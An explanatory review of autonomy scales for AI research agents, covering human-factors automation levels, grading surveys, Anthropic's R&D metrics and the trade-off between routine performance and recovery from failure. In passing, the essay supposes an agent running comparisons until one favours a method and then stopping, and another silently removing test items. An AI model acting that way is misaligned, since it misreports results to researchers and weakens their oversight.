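# Autonomy levels for AI research agents: efficiency, reliability and the division of work between people and AI

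## What does it mean for a research agent to be more or less autonomous?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next steps within it. Some agents only search the literature. Others analyse data, write and run code or control laboratory robots, and a few carry out the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment to written report. Such agents predate the language models that most of them now use. Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s, represented rival hypotheses about yeast genetics in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to make new discoveries this way in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

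Many useful scientific AI systems fall outside the definition. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence very well, but people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. King accepts that such predictors are impressive but denies that prediction alone amounts to scientific autonomy.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system is designed to work without a person's involvement. Research is made of different jobs, and a person can keep some and hand over others, so a research agent's autonomy is not a single quantity.

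In a small, routine machine learning project, a lab might test whether a small language model solves more unseen maths problems when it is trained on problems with worked solutions instead of the usual final answers alone. Somebody has to find out what earlier work reported, train the model both ways (several times each, because results vary with the random starting point), score every version on problems kept out of training, and decide whether the difference is real and what to try next.

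### Four stages, ten levels

The usual way to divide such work comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that a machine can take over, and later writers often call them stages:

- **Information acquisition** is gathering material. In the project: finding earlier papers, downloading problem sets, collecting the scores of finished runs.
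- **Information analysis** is working out what the material means, for instance whether a gain of three percentage points is larger than the ordinary spread between runs.
- **Decision selection** is picking what to do: which comparison to run next, when to stop, which conclusion to report.
- **Action implementation** is doing it: editing the code, launching the training job, writing up the result.

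A phrase like "decision implementation" combines deciding what to do with doing it, but an agent can do one without the other. It can choose the next run and leave a person to launch it, or launch a run that a person has chosen. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes a class of agents of the second kind, which carry out a series of experiments or a standard analysis while people supply the direction and the initial hypothesis.

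Within each stage, automation can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale for this range is older than the four stages. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced it for remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous vehicles did not exist, and the levels were a way to get some of the benefit without full autonomy. The list below applies the short form that most people now cite to one decision in the project.

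| Level | What the computer does | Choosing the next training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The researcher thinks of a run and launches it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists every run the budget allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent offers a shortlist of three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends one run |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent launches the run after a yes |
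| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent launches in an hour unless the researcher objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The agent launches the run and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The researcher has to ask what is running |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it chooses to | The agent mentions the run if it sees a reason to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent carries on whatever the researcher does |

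Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person approves it. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person objects, and from level 8 the person may not know there was anything to approve.

The short form also leaves out much of the original table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) revisited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The original ran to three pages and listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and a research project contains hundreds of those. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

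### The project as a profile

We can describe an agent's autonomy as a profile, with one level for each stage. The ten levels describe decisions, so they fit the other stages only loosely, but well enough to compare two ways the lab might set up its agent.

| Stage | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 9: the agent searches alone and mentions what it thinks worth mentioning | 4: the agent proposes a reading list and the researcher settles it |
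| Information analysis | 7: the agent runs the statistics and always reports them | 4: the agent drafts one reading of the results and the researcher decides what they mean |
| Decision selection | 3: the agent offers a shortlist of next runs | 8: the agent picks the next run and tells the researcher if asked |
| Action implementation | 5: the agent launches a run after approval | 8: the agent launches runs and tells the researcher if asked |

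Both columns average 6. The average is dubious because the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9, but a single grade for the whole project has to combine the numbers somehow. The two set-ups would go wrong differently. Under A, the agent might miss a paper showing that the gain from worked solutions disappears on harder problems, and the researcher might never hear of it. Under B, the researcher knows the literature, but the agent could keep running comparisons until one happened to favour the method, and then stop. This is a well-known way to produce a false positive, and the researcher would discover it only by asking for the full list of runs.

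The field's history is another reason to expect uneven profiles. According to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), some parts of research became formal enough for software to execute before others did, so automation accumulated unevenly across the process.

A profile does not show how the stages affect one another. In set-up A, the researcher chooses the experiment, at level 3, but from a shortlist based on a literature search they have barely seen. Johnson and colleagues use this kind of case to question whether the levels form an ordering at all. If one party gathers the options and can also filter them, and the other has no independent way to know what they were, it is not obvious that the party making the choice holds the power.

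### When "more automation" has an answer

Human factors researchers use the *degree of automation* to compare how automated different systems are. It ranks systems but has no units. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it automates a stage at a higher level, or if it automates a later stage rather than an earlier one. A system that reaches higher levels and also covers more stages therefore ranks higher.

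This is often enough to tell which of two set-ups is more automated. If the last entry of set-up A rises from 5 to 7, so that the agent launches approved choices without a second approval, the degree of automation increases. An agent that only recommends the next run ranks above one that only recommends how to interpret the last run, because both have the same level of automation but the first has it at a later stage.

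The ordering fails when one agent has a higher level and the other acts at a later stage. For example, one agent might analyse results by itself and report afterwards (analysis at level 7), while another only offers a shortlist of next experiments (decision selection at level 3). Ranking them would require knowing how many levels of analysis equal one level of decision selection, and nobody has a scale for that. The same problem applies to set-ups A and B, since A has higher levels in the two early stages and B in the two late ones. Neither can be ranked as more autonomous, though one may well be the better choice for a lab.

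### Autonomy is not capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Capability is how well an agent performs on tasks, typically on benchmarks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a rather weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. In the project, the lab could switch to a much better model without changing any entry in the profile.

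Feng and colleagues distinguish a third property, agency, which for practical purposes is the range of actions open to the system. In their example, an agent that processes figures in the background all day with access only to a calculator has low agency but high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agency also covers whether an action can be undone. Whether an agent needs permission to delete a data set is a matter of autonomy, but permission doesn't make the data recoverable, so whether a backup exists is a matter of agency.

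In practice people mix these up. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, when what they ought to measure is how much involvement the agent asks of its user. (Several groups have written autonomy scales specially for AI agents, some of them built around the user's role.)

Autonomy has two everyday senses, which Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency (getting by without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A robot vacuum cleaner has the first. A machine in the middle of the ten-level list could be called semi-autonomous because of its level, fully autonomous because it can do every part of the task work, or not autonomous at all because it acts only when a person directs it. Autonomy also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough one. The driverless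 cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a robot race, were fully autonomous at following a given course but could not fetch groceries. A reader therefore learns little from the statement that an agent is autonomous without knowing the task. The term could describe both an agent that tunes one training run overnight and an agent that decides whether the method works.

### Efficiency and reliability

People usually hand work to an agent for efficiency, meaning more useful output per unit of human time, elapsed time or money. An agent can improve one of these measures while worsening another. One that launches forty training runs overnight saves days and nearly all of the researcher's attention, but may cost far more in computing than a careful person who would have run six. The savings also depend on where the bottleneck is. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) places it increasingly in human decisions,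 such as setting objectives, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, because software now handles much of the data preparation and simulation. If so, agents would save the most time by taking over these decisions, which are also where a person's judgement does most to stop a bad experiment.

Reliability is how often the results are right and how well errors get caught and repaired. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly. It leaves out the plain success rate and measures four other things: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small disturbances, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do.

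Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successes on each task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half of the time scores 0, though both have a success rate of 50%. A lab can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but it can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given attempt. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This finding is about AI agents in general, and research may differ.

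Efficiency and reliability can rise together. An agent that trains each version of the model ten times, where a busy person would have done it twice, gives the lab a faster and better answer. But reliability can fall as efficiency rises if the time saved is time someone would have spent checking the work. Suppose a researcher who approves every run gets through 10 comparisons in a 40-hour week, and 9 of them are right. Without the approvals, the same 40 hours cover 100 comparisons, of which 70 are right. Correct results per hour have gone up almost eightfold, while the chance that any given result is correct has dropped from 90% to 70%. The lab is better off if it can easily tell which 70 are right, but otherwise it has less reason to act on any one result. Efficiency is also hard to measure because it is defined by useful results, and a lab can count its comparisons at the end of the week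 but may not learn for months which were useful. Decades of experiments have studied how large this tradeoff is in practice, both for routine work and for recovery from errors.

### Must more automation mean less human control?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate axes and claims that good design can score high on both. He objects to placing person and machine at opposite ends of a single line, where every gain in automation is a loss of human control. A phone camera, for example, sets aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the person holding it chooses the picture, previews it and can tap to move the focus. Some tasks do call for a lot of one and little of the other. An airbag must deploy too quickly for a person to control it, while people learning the piano want to play it themselves.

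The fullest example is a device for pain relief after surgery, which could be designed in four ways. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors has more automation, but the patient has no say and the sensors cannot measure pain. A hand-held trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of several minutes between doses as a safeguard. Shneiderman favours a fourth design, which keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, explains the limits to the patient, and lets staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

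Shneiderman regards the four-stage model as a refinement of the same mistake, with full automation still the underlying goal. That is harsh, because Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and made the effect on human performance the main test. The separate stages also answer much of the objection. In the camera example, the machine does much of the analysis and action while the person makes the main decision, and a profile can easily record that.

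Rating each stage separately does not fully capture Shneiderman's distinction between human control and machine autonomy. In the pump design Shneiderman favours, the patient requests a dose and the machine chooses how much to give. Both belong to decision selection and each makes the other work better, but a single level for that stage has to treat more of one as less of the other. Shneiderman offers no replacement measurement and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as still to be developed, so for now it is hard to assign a value on the second axis. Labs can still build agents that give people more control. For example, two agents might both launch training runs on their own and report afterwards, which puts both at level 7 for the action stage. If one has a live display of every run, a stop button and saved copies of each version of the model, while the other only sends an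 email when it has finished, the researcher has far more control over the first.

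## How are AI research agents graded, and do the scales agree?

Most of the scales written for AI agents since 2025 rate each agent with a single number, usually between 0 and 5. The scales measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable even though the numbering is similar. An agent that never needs its user can score near the top of a scale that measures independence from the user and near the bottom of one that measures how much of the research process the agent covers.

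### Grading by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves for its user, who is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. To illustrate the differences, they imagine giving the same request at every level, with the model, tools and computer unchanged. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

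At level 1 the user does the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code once the user starts on a data set. The user has to break the question into parts and decide what to do first.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's jobs at any time, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.

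At level 3 the user may no longer be able to take over. The agent does the work and asks for advice, such as which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. A user who dislikes the plan has to ask for a new one. In one example, the user wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent drops the analysis. The user can still pause the agent and have it redo earlier work.

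At level 4, the agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It asks the user for a password at a login screen, skips other articles it cannot open, and chooses its own data sets. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a format it has already picked, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

At level 5, the agent turns the user's request into a finished report, with code and figures, and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

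The scale combines how often the agent asks for help with how much the user can do without being asked, but these can vary independently. A lab could build an agent that never stops to ask but lets the researcher pause it, edit its plan or take over a job, and many researchers would probably like to have one. That agent would need as little help as one at level 5 but give its user the controls of level 2, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

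### One system at level 2 and level 4

*AutoResearch AI* grades research systems by who directs the work, who carries it out, who decides whether the results are valid and who is accountable for them. At L0, people do all of this. At L1, they use AI for limited help, such as searching or drafting. At L2, the AI does substantial work, sometimes across a whole pipeline, but people decide whether a line of research should continue and whether its results are good enough to use. At L3, the AI can make credible progress across several stages without a person routinely checking each important step. At L4, it can do research from end to end without needing a person for ordinary progress. The survey finds no mature example of L3 and treats L4 as an upper bound for analysis.

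Another survey, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, starts from five properties of a system:

- **Initiative:** who selects the problem or the next action.
- **Judgment:** who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported.
- **Execution:** whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval at each step.
- **Iteration:** whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results.
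- **Accountability:** whether its developers disclose the prompts, the records of each run and the points where people intervened.

Ding and colleagues derive levels L0 to L5 from these. An L2 system completes one bounded stage of research by itself, and an L3 system chains several stages, from idea to report. At L4, results inform the choice of the next step. L5 is open-ended research, which they regard as an aspiration.

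Both surveys grade The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments in code, writes a paper and simulates a peer review of it. The table adds two other ways to classify it.

| Source | What decides the grade | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearch AI*, L0 to L4 | Who controls, executes and validates the work | L2 |
| Ding and colleagues, L0 to L5 | How many stages the system covers, and whether results feed back | L4 |
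| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | What the user does | Not graded; probably close to 5 |
| King, four classes of system | Which parts of science the system brings together | Discussed as an agentic scientific system |

The two surveys hardly disagree about the facts. Ding and colleagues rate the system L4 because its results influence what it does next, although they add that an internal score drives this loop, not an outside check. *AutoResearch AI* rates it L2 because people still have to judge whether its hypotheses, results and manuscripts are valid, new and reproducible. The ratings are compatible because a system can have a feedback loop and still need people to check everything it produces.

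The entry for Feng and colleagues is an inference from how their scale defines users. People give The AI Scientist a topic and a code template before it starts, and Ding and colleagues record no other human involvement. Every user on the Feng scale makes an initial request, so someone who then leaves the system alone is close to an observer.

King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that combine scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and the revision of theories, and warns that writing a research paper is not enough to qualify. King discusses the system called The AI Scientist under agentic scientific systems, which plan and carry out computational research in many steps. King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5 and reports reliability separately, so a high autonomy level does not imply that the results are right.

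The gap between scales is even wider for two less famous systems. CAMEO, a materials research platform from 2020, uses each physical measurement to select its next experiment, so Ding and colleagues code it as L4, though they also list approval at each step as one of the ways people are involved. They code Proactive Reviewer, which reviews papers, as L2 because it covers only one stage, even though it runs without human input once started. Feng and colleagues' scale would roughly reverse the order, since CAMEO's user is busy throughout and Proactive Reviewer's user has nothing to do.

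This is odd because approval at each step is part of Ding and colleagues' own execution property. But their levels depend mainly on how many stages a system covers and whether it has a feedback loop, and combining the five properties into one number removes most of the information about approvals. A lab that wants to know how much of its researchers' time a system will take would do better to read the entry for human involvement and ignore the level.

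Whether research agents have reached level 4 depends on which survey's scale is used. Nine of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues coded reach L4, while *AutoResearch AI* places no current system at that level.

### Would two people give the same grade?

In the study by Ding and colleagues, one person classified all the systems from the full text of each paper. A second person classified a random sample of ten without seeing the first person's answers. The two agreed on which materials the developers had released in 90% of cases, on how a system checked that its output was new in 60%, and on the autonomy level in only 50%.

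That is five systems out of ten, and with so few systems the underlying rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The survey also places systems at only three levels of autonomy (L2, L3 and L4). Two people picking among three levels at random would agree about a third of the time, so the result is only a little better than guessing.

The second coder also had less information, because they read only the abstracts. An abstract may not mention that a person chose the topic or approved each experiment, so this probably explains some of the disagreement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the coders agreed most on released materials, and Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code or prompts either. The simpler explanation is that coders can look for a code release but have to interpret a level. Having two coders read the full papers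 would settle the matter. Ding and colleagues leave that for later work and meanwhile treat their levels as coarse labels.

Some grades also depend on whether the coder believes the developers. A system's level is the highest degree of autonomy it reaches, so a single feature can decide it. Claw AI Lab is one of nine systems graded L4 because its developers report a closed loop, but their released material does not show how the feedback works. Ding and colleagues mark the grade as a claim. A stricter coder could reasonably have graded the system lower.

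Feng and colleagues propose grading agents with an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If it still falls short, the user offers advice, as at level 3, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. Its level is the first one at which it passes.

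The level then depends on the success threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. It is a level 5 agent if the threshold is 60%, level 4 if it is 75%, and level 3 if it is 90%. Two evaluators could run the same test and publish different levels unless they agreed on the threshold first.

The test also measures capability, although Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. It does detect some design choices, because an agent built to wait for permission will stall when nobody answers. But an agent that never asks for anything and often gets the answer wrong will fail the first round too, and be rated below level 5 even though it was designed to run unattended. It would move up the scale if the lab swapped in a better model and changed nothing else.

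### Grading the tasks instead of the agent

Another approach is to list the tasks that make up research and rate how far AI has taken over each one. Economists often study automation this way, using O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. The entry closest to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, therefore lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

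Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks | Directs closely and puts the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
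| 5 | Works from end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings Epoch AI published with the list are its staff's opinions, which it calls "quite subjective". But because each rating is for one task, readers can see which tasks they would rate differently, which they can't do with a single grade for a whole system.

Ratings can also differ widely between tasks within one project. In 99 ratings of real work, the ZGCM-1 team rated operational tasks as high as L4 and algorithm design at L2, so an overall grade of L3 would describe neither.

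Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) condenses such ratings into one percentage. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure builds on Epoch AI's rubric, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company wants to know when AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

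The scales differ on what it means for AI to lead research. On Epoch AI's rubric, when AI leads the work, a person still supervises it and approves the output. *AutoResearch AI* uses "AI-led" for L3, which a system reaches only when people no longer have to check its work routinely, so most work that earns a 4 from Epoch AI would stay at L2 there. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, could therefore be true in Epoch AI's sense even if none of that work reached L3.

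The jump from under 1% to 26% also partly reflects the choice to measure the share of work above a threshold. If 100 equally weighted tasks were all rated 3 in February and 26 of them had moved up to 4 by August, the share led by AI would rise from zero to 26%, while the average rating would rise only from 3 to 3.26. If every task instead moved from 1 to 3, research would change greatly but the share would stay at zero. Anyone following the trend would want to see the full distribution of ratings and know that the raters applied the same standard in both months. Consistency is a greater concern than usual when the raters are AI models, because a company may replace them between measurements.

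The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude's 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, a project would still take 74% of its original time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, since AI also speeds up work that it does not lead, or lower if people spend a lot of time checking.

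METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust, although Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures like the 26% from inside the company.

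### What a reader can take from a level

A level is informative to someone who knows the scale and what it grades. A lab that buys a level 4 agent, as Feng and colleagues define it, should expect the agent to interrupt only when it gets stuck or needs approval. L2 in *AutoResearch AI* means that somebody has to validate the results before anyone relies on them. Neither grade gives the chance that a result is correct, and a higher level is not in itself better. *AutoResearch AI* explicitly does not treat its levels as a ranking of what is desirable in science.

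A level applies only to a particular set-up, so two products that use the same model may have different levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, and they would require a new certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. For example, an agent that becomes able to edit a database ought to ask for approval in situations it did not face before.

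Levels can also mislead about risk. Some companies' safety policies treat an AI system's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. By that test, a level 5 agent that succeeds looks more dangerous than a level 4 agent that fails because it needs a person's approval. Feng and colleagues point out that the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only one click. They also worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. Such users provide no more of a check than an observer does, but the agent would still have a level 4 certificate.

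## What happens to routine work and to recovery from errors as more is automated?

Aviation and process control (running plants such as power stations and chemical works) automated much of their work decades before research did. Engineers and psychologists who studied the results found that automation improves performance while it works, but that people who rely on it often cope badly when it fails. Both effects appear to grow with the degree of automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

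Wickens, who also helped devise the four-stage model, counts automation as failing both when it breaks down and when it behaves differently from what its user expects, as in the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A research agent would fail in the second way if it removed all unreadable maths problems from a test set without telling its user.

### Why people recover badly

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained that designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operator may have spent months watching the process instead of controlling it.

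The first difficulty in recovering from a fault is noticing it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

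An operator who does notice a problem has to work out what is happening. This takes *situation awareness*, which means knowing the current state of a system, what that state implies and where it is heading. Situation awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Wickens adds that people remember what they have done better than what they have watched, so an operator who leaves decisions to the automation knows less about the resulting state of the system.

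When a process goes wrong, the operator has to step in with skills that may have faded. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After long enough as a monitor, the expert may control the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. The job also needs more skill than usual at that point, because the process is already behaving abnormally. Bainbridge also worried that, while the first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, their successors would never have learned how. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

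Wickens describes an experiment that shows the effect on a small scale. People moved a simulated robot arm past hazards to a target. Some steered manually, some followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates made the line lead into a table, and the collision warning failed too. The autopilot had given the fastest and most accurate routine performance but led to the worst performance on the seventh trial. The line alone had helped somewhat in routine work and did little harm when it was wrong.

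### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether this pattern held more widely. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as finding faults in a process, flying, or managing air traffic.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by how well people did. They tied two conditions on performance if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the rankings put pairs of conditions in the same order. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Without ties, a tau of .5 means the more automated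 condition did better in three pairs out of four.

The table gives the average tau across experiments for each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | .509 |
| Performance on that task after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | .291 |
| Performance on the second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
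| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

The evidence is firmest for routine performance, which improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments. Three found no relation and one found the opposite. In five of nine experiments, people who had worked with more automation did the task less well by hand once the automation had stopped completely. The average relation was significantly negative (*p* = .031), but the evidence is thinner than for routine performance.

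Workload tended to fall, though the average narrowly missed statistical significance. Six experiments found a strong decrease, two a strong increase and four no relation. An increase is plausible because supervising a machine can be work too. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two, and the average was only just significant. The proposed mechanism therefore has weaker support than the trade-off it is meant to explain. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, later pooled far more data on one link in that mechanism and found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

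The kind of automation seemed to matter as well as the amount. In the six experiments that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select actions, tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable once automation relieves them of choosing what to do. They advised anyone worried about recovery to keep people at least partly involved in selecting and carrying out actions. They doubted the older rule that a medium level of automation is best, since they found no level below which automation brought its benefits without drawbacks.

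*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation whose results fit this advice. When the computer located and identified targets but the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

However, judging by the scores for the individual experiments, the figure of −.90 seems to come from only two of the six, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The boundary is plausible, and the robot arm experiment is consistent with it, but two experiments from one group can't show that it holds across industries. Rankings also don't show the size of an effect, so a tau of −.337 is compatible with people recovering a few seconds later or with their crashing the plane.

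### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in one and showed no relation in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The pooled result for recovery therefore comes almost entirely from people who had learned their task a few hours earlier.

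In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They compared a manual procedure with three degrees of computer support for carrying it out. During the procedure, a valve that should have closed stayed open. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall. The study found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure.

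Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation).

Their first point was that the test involved the wrong kind of failure. A plant valve failed while the support system kept working, and a more automated aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. In a fair test, the aid itself would become unavailable or recommend a wrong step. This is a good argument about the model's exact prediction but a less convincing one about automation in general, because the open valve also kept the automated procedure from moving on to its next step. A crew left with a stalled procedure has much the same problem whichever component caused it.

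The second objection concerned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared their ratings with experts'. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the 2014 meta-analysis had also included indirect measures of awareness. That is true, but it weakens the meta-analysis more than it supports their measure. The surprising rise in awareness is probably the least secure of their findings.

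Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' opinions had received too little weight. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, as the model predicts. Their ratings could reflect a real risk that the scenarios did not reveal, or merely unfamiliarity with a new system.

Fourth, eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios, and the effects on response time and task performance remained far from significant (*p* = .78 and .70). This answers much of the objection, although it can't rule out a small effect, which could matter a good deal in a nuclear plant.

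The last objection was that the study had not measured routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance comes with worse performance during failures. An earlier simulator experiment provides part of the missing evidence. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting performance during failures, awareness or workload. But this is not a clean test either, because most of the participants were engineers instead of licensed operators, they worked alone and they did not have to use the automated system.

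Studies of nuclear plants disagree about how automation affects situation awareness. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness, while Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite effect on awareness.

Wickens and colleagues call the model's application to complex workplaces an open issue, and this seems right. Accident reports show that experienced pilots sometimes lose track of what their automation is doing, with terrible results, but they can't show how often pilots recover, because a smooth recovery seldom leads to an investigation. A better experiment would give professionals an aid that works for a long time and then misleads them, and would measure both routine work and recovery. It would need many crews, because each crew's response to a first surprise can be measured only once.

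### When is more automation worth its failures?

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can be the better choice, depending on how much time each success saves, how serious each failure is and how often failures happen.

Suppose that the lab from the maths-training project can set up its agent in two ways. With low automation, the agent analyses each comparison and the researcher chooses the next one. A success saves 2 hours, and a failure costs 10 hours because the researcher knows the project well enough to find the mistake quickly. With high automation, the agent also chooses and launches the comparisons. A success now saves 4 hours, but a failure costs 150, perhaps because colleagues spend weeks building on a false result. If *p* is the share of jobs that fail, the expected gains per job in hours are:

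- Low automation: 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*
- High automation: 4(1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 4 − 154*p*

| Failure rate | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.94 hours | 3.23 hours |
| 2% | 1.76 hours | 0.92 hours |
| 3% | 1.64 hours | −0.62 hours |

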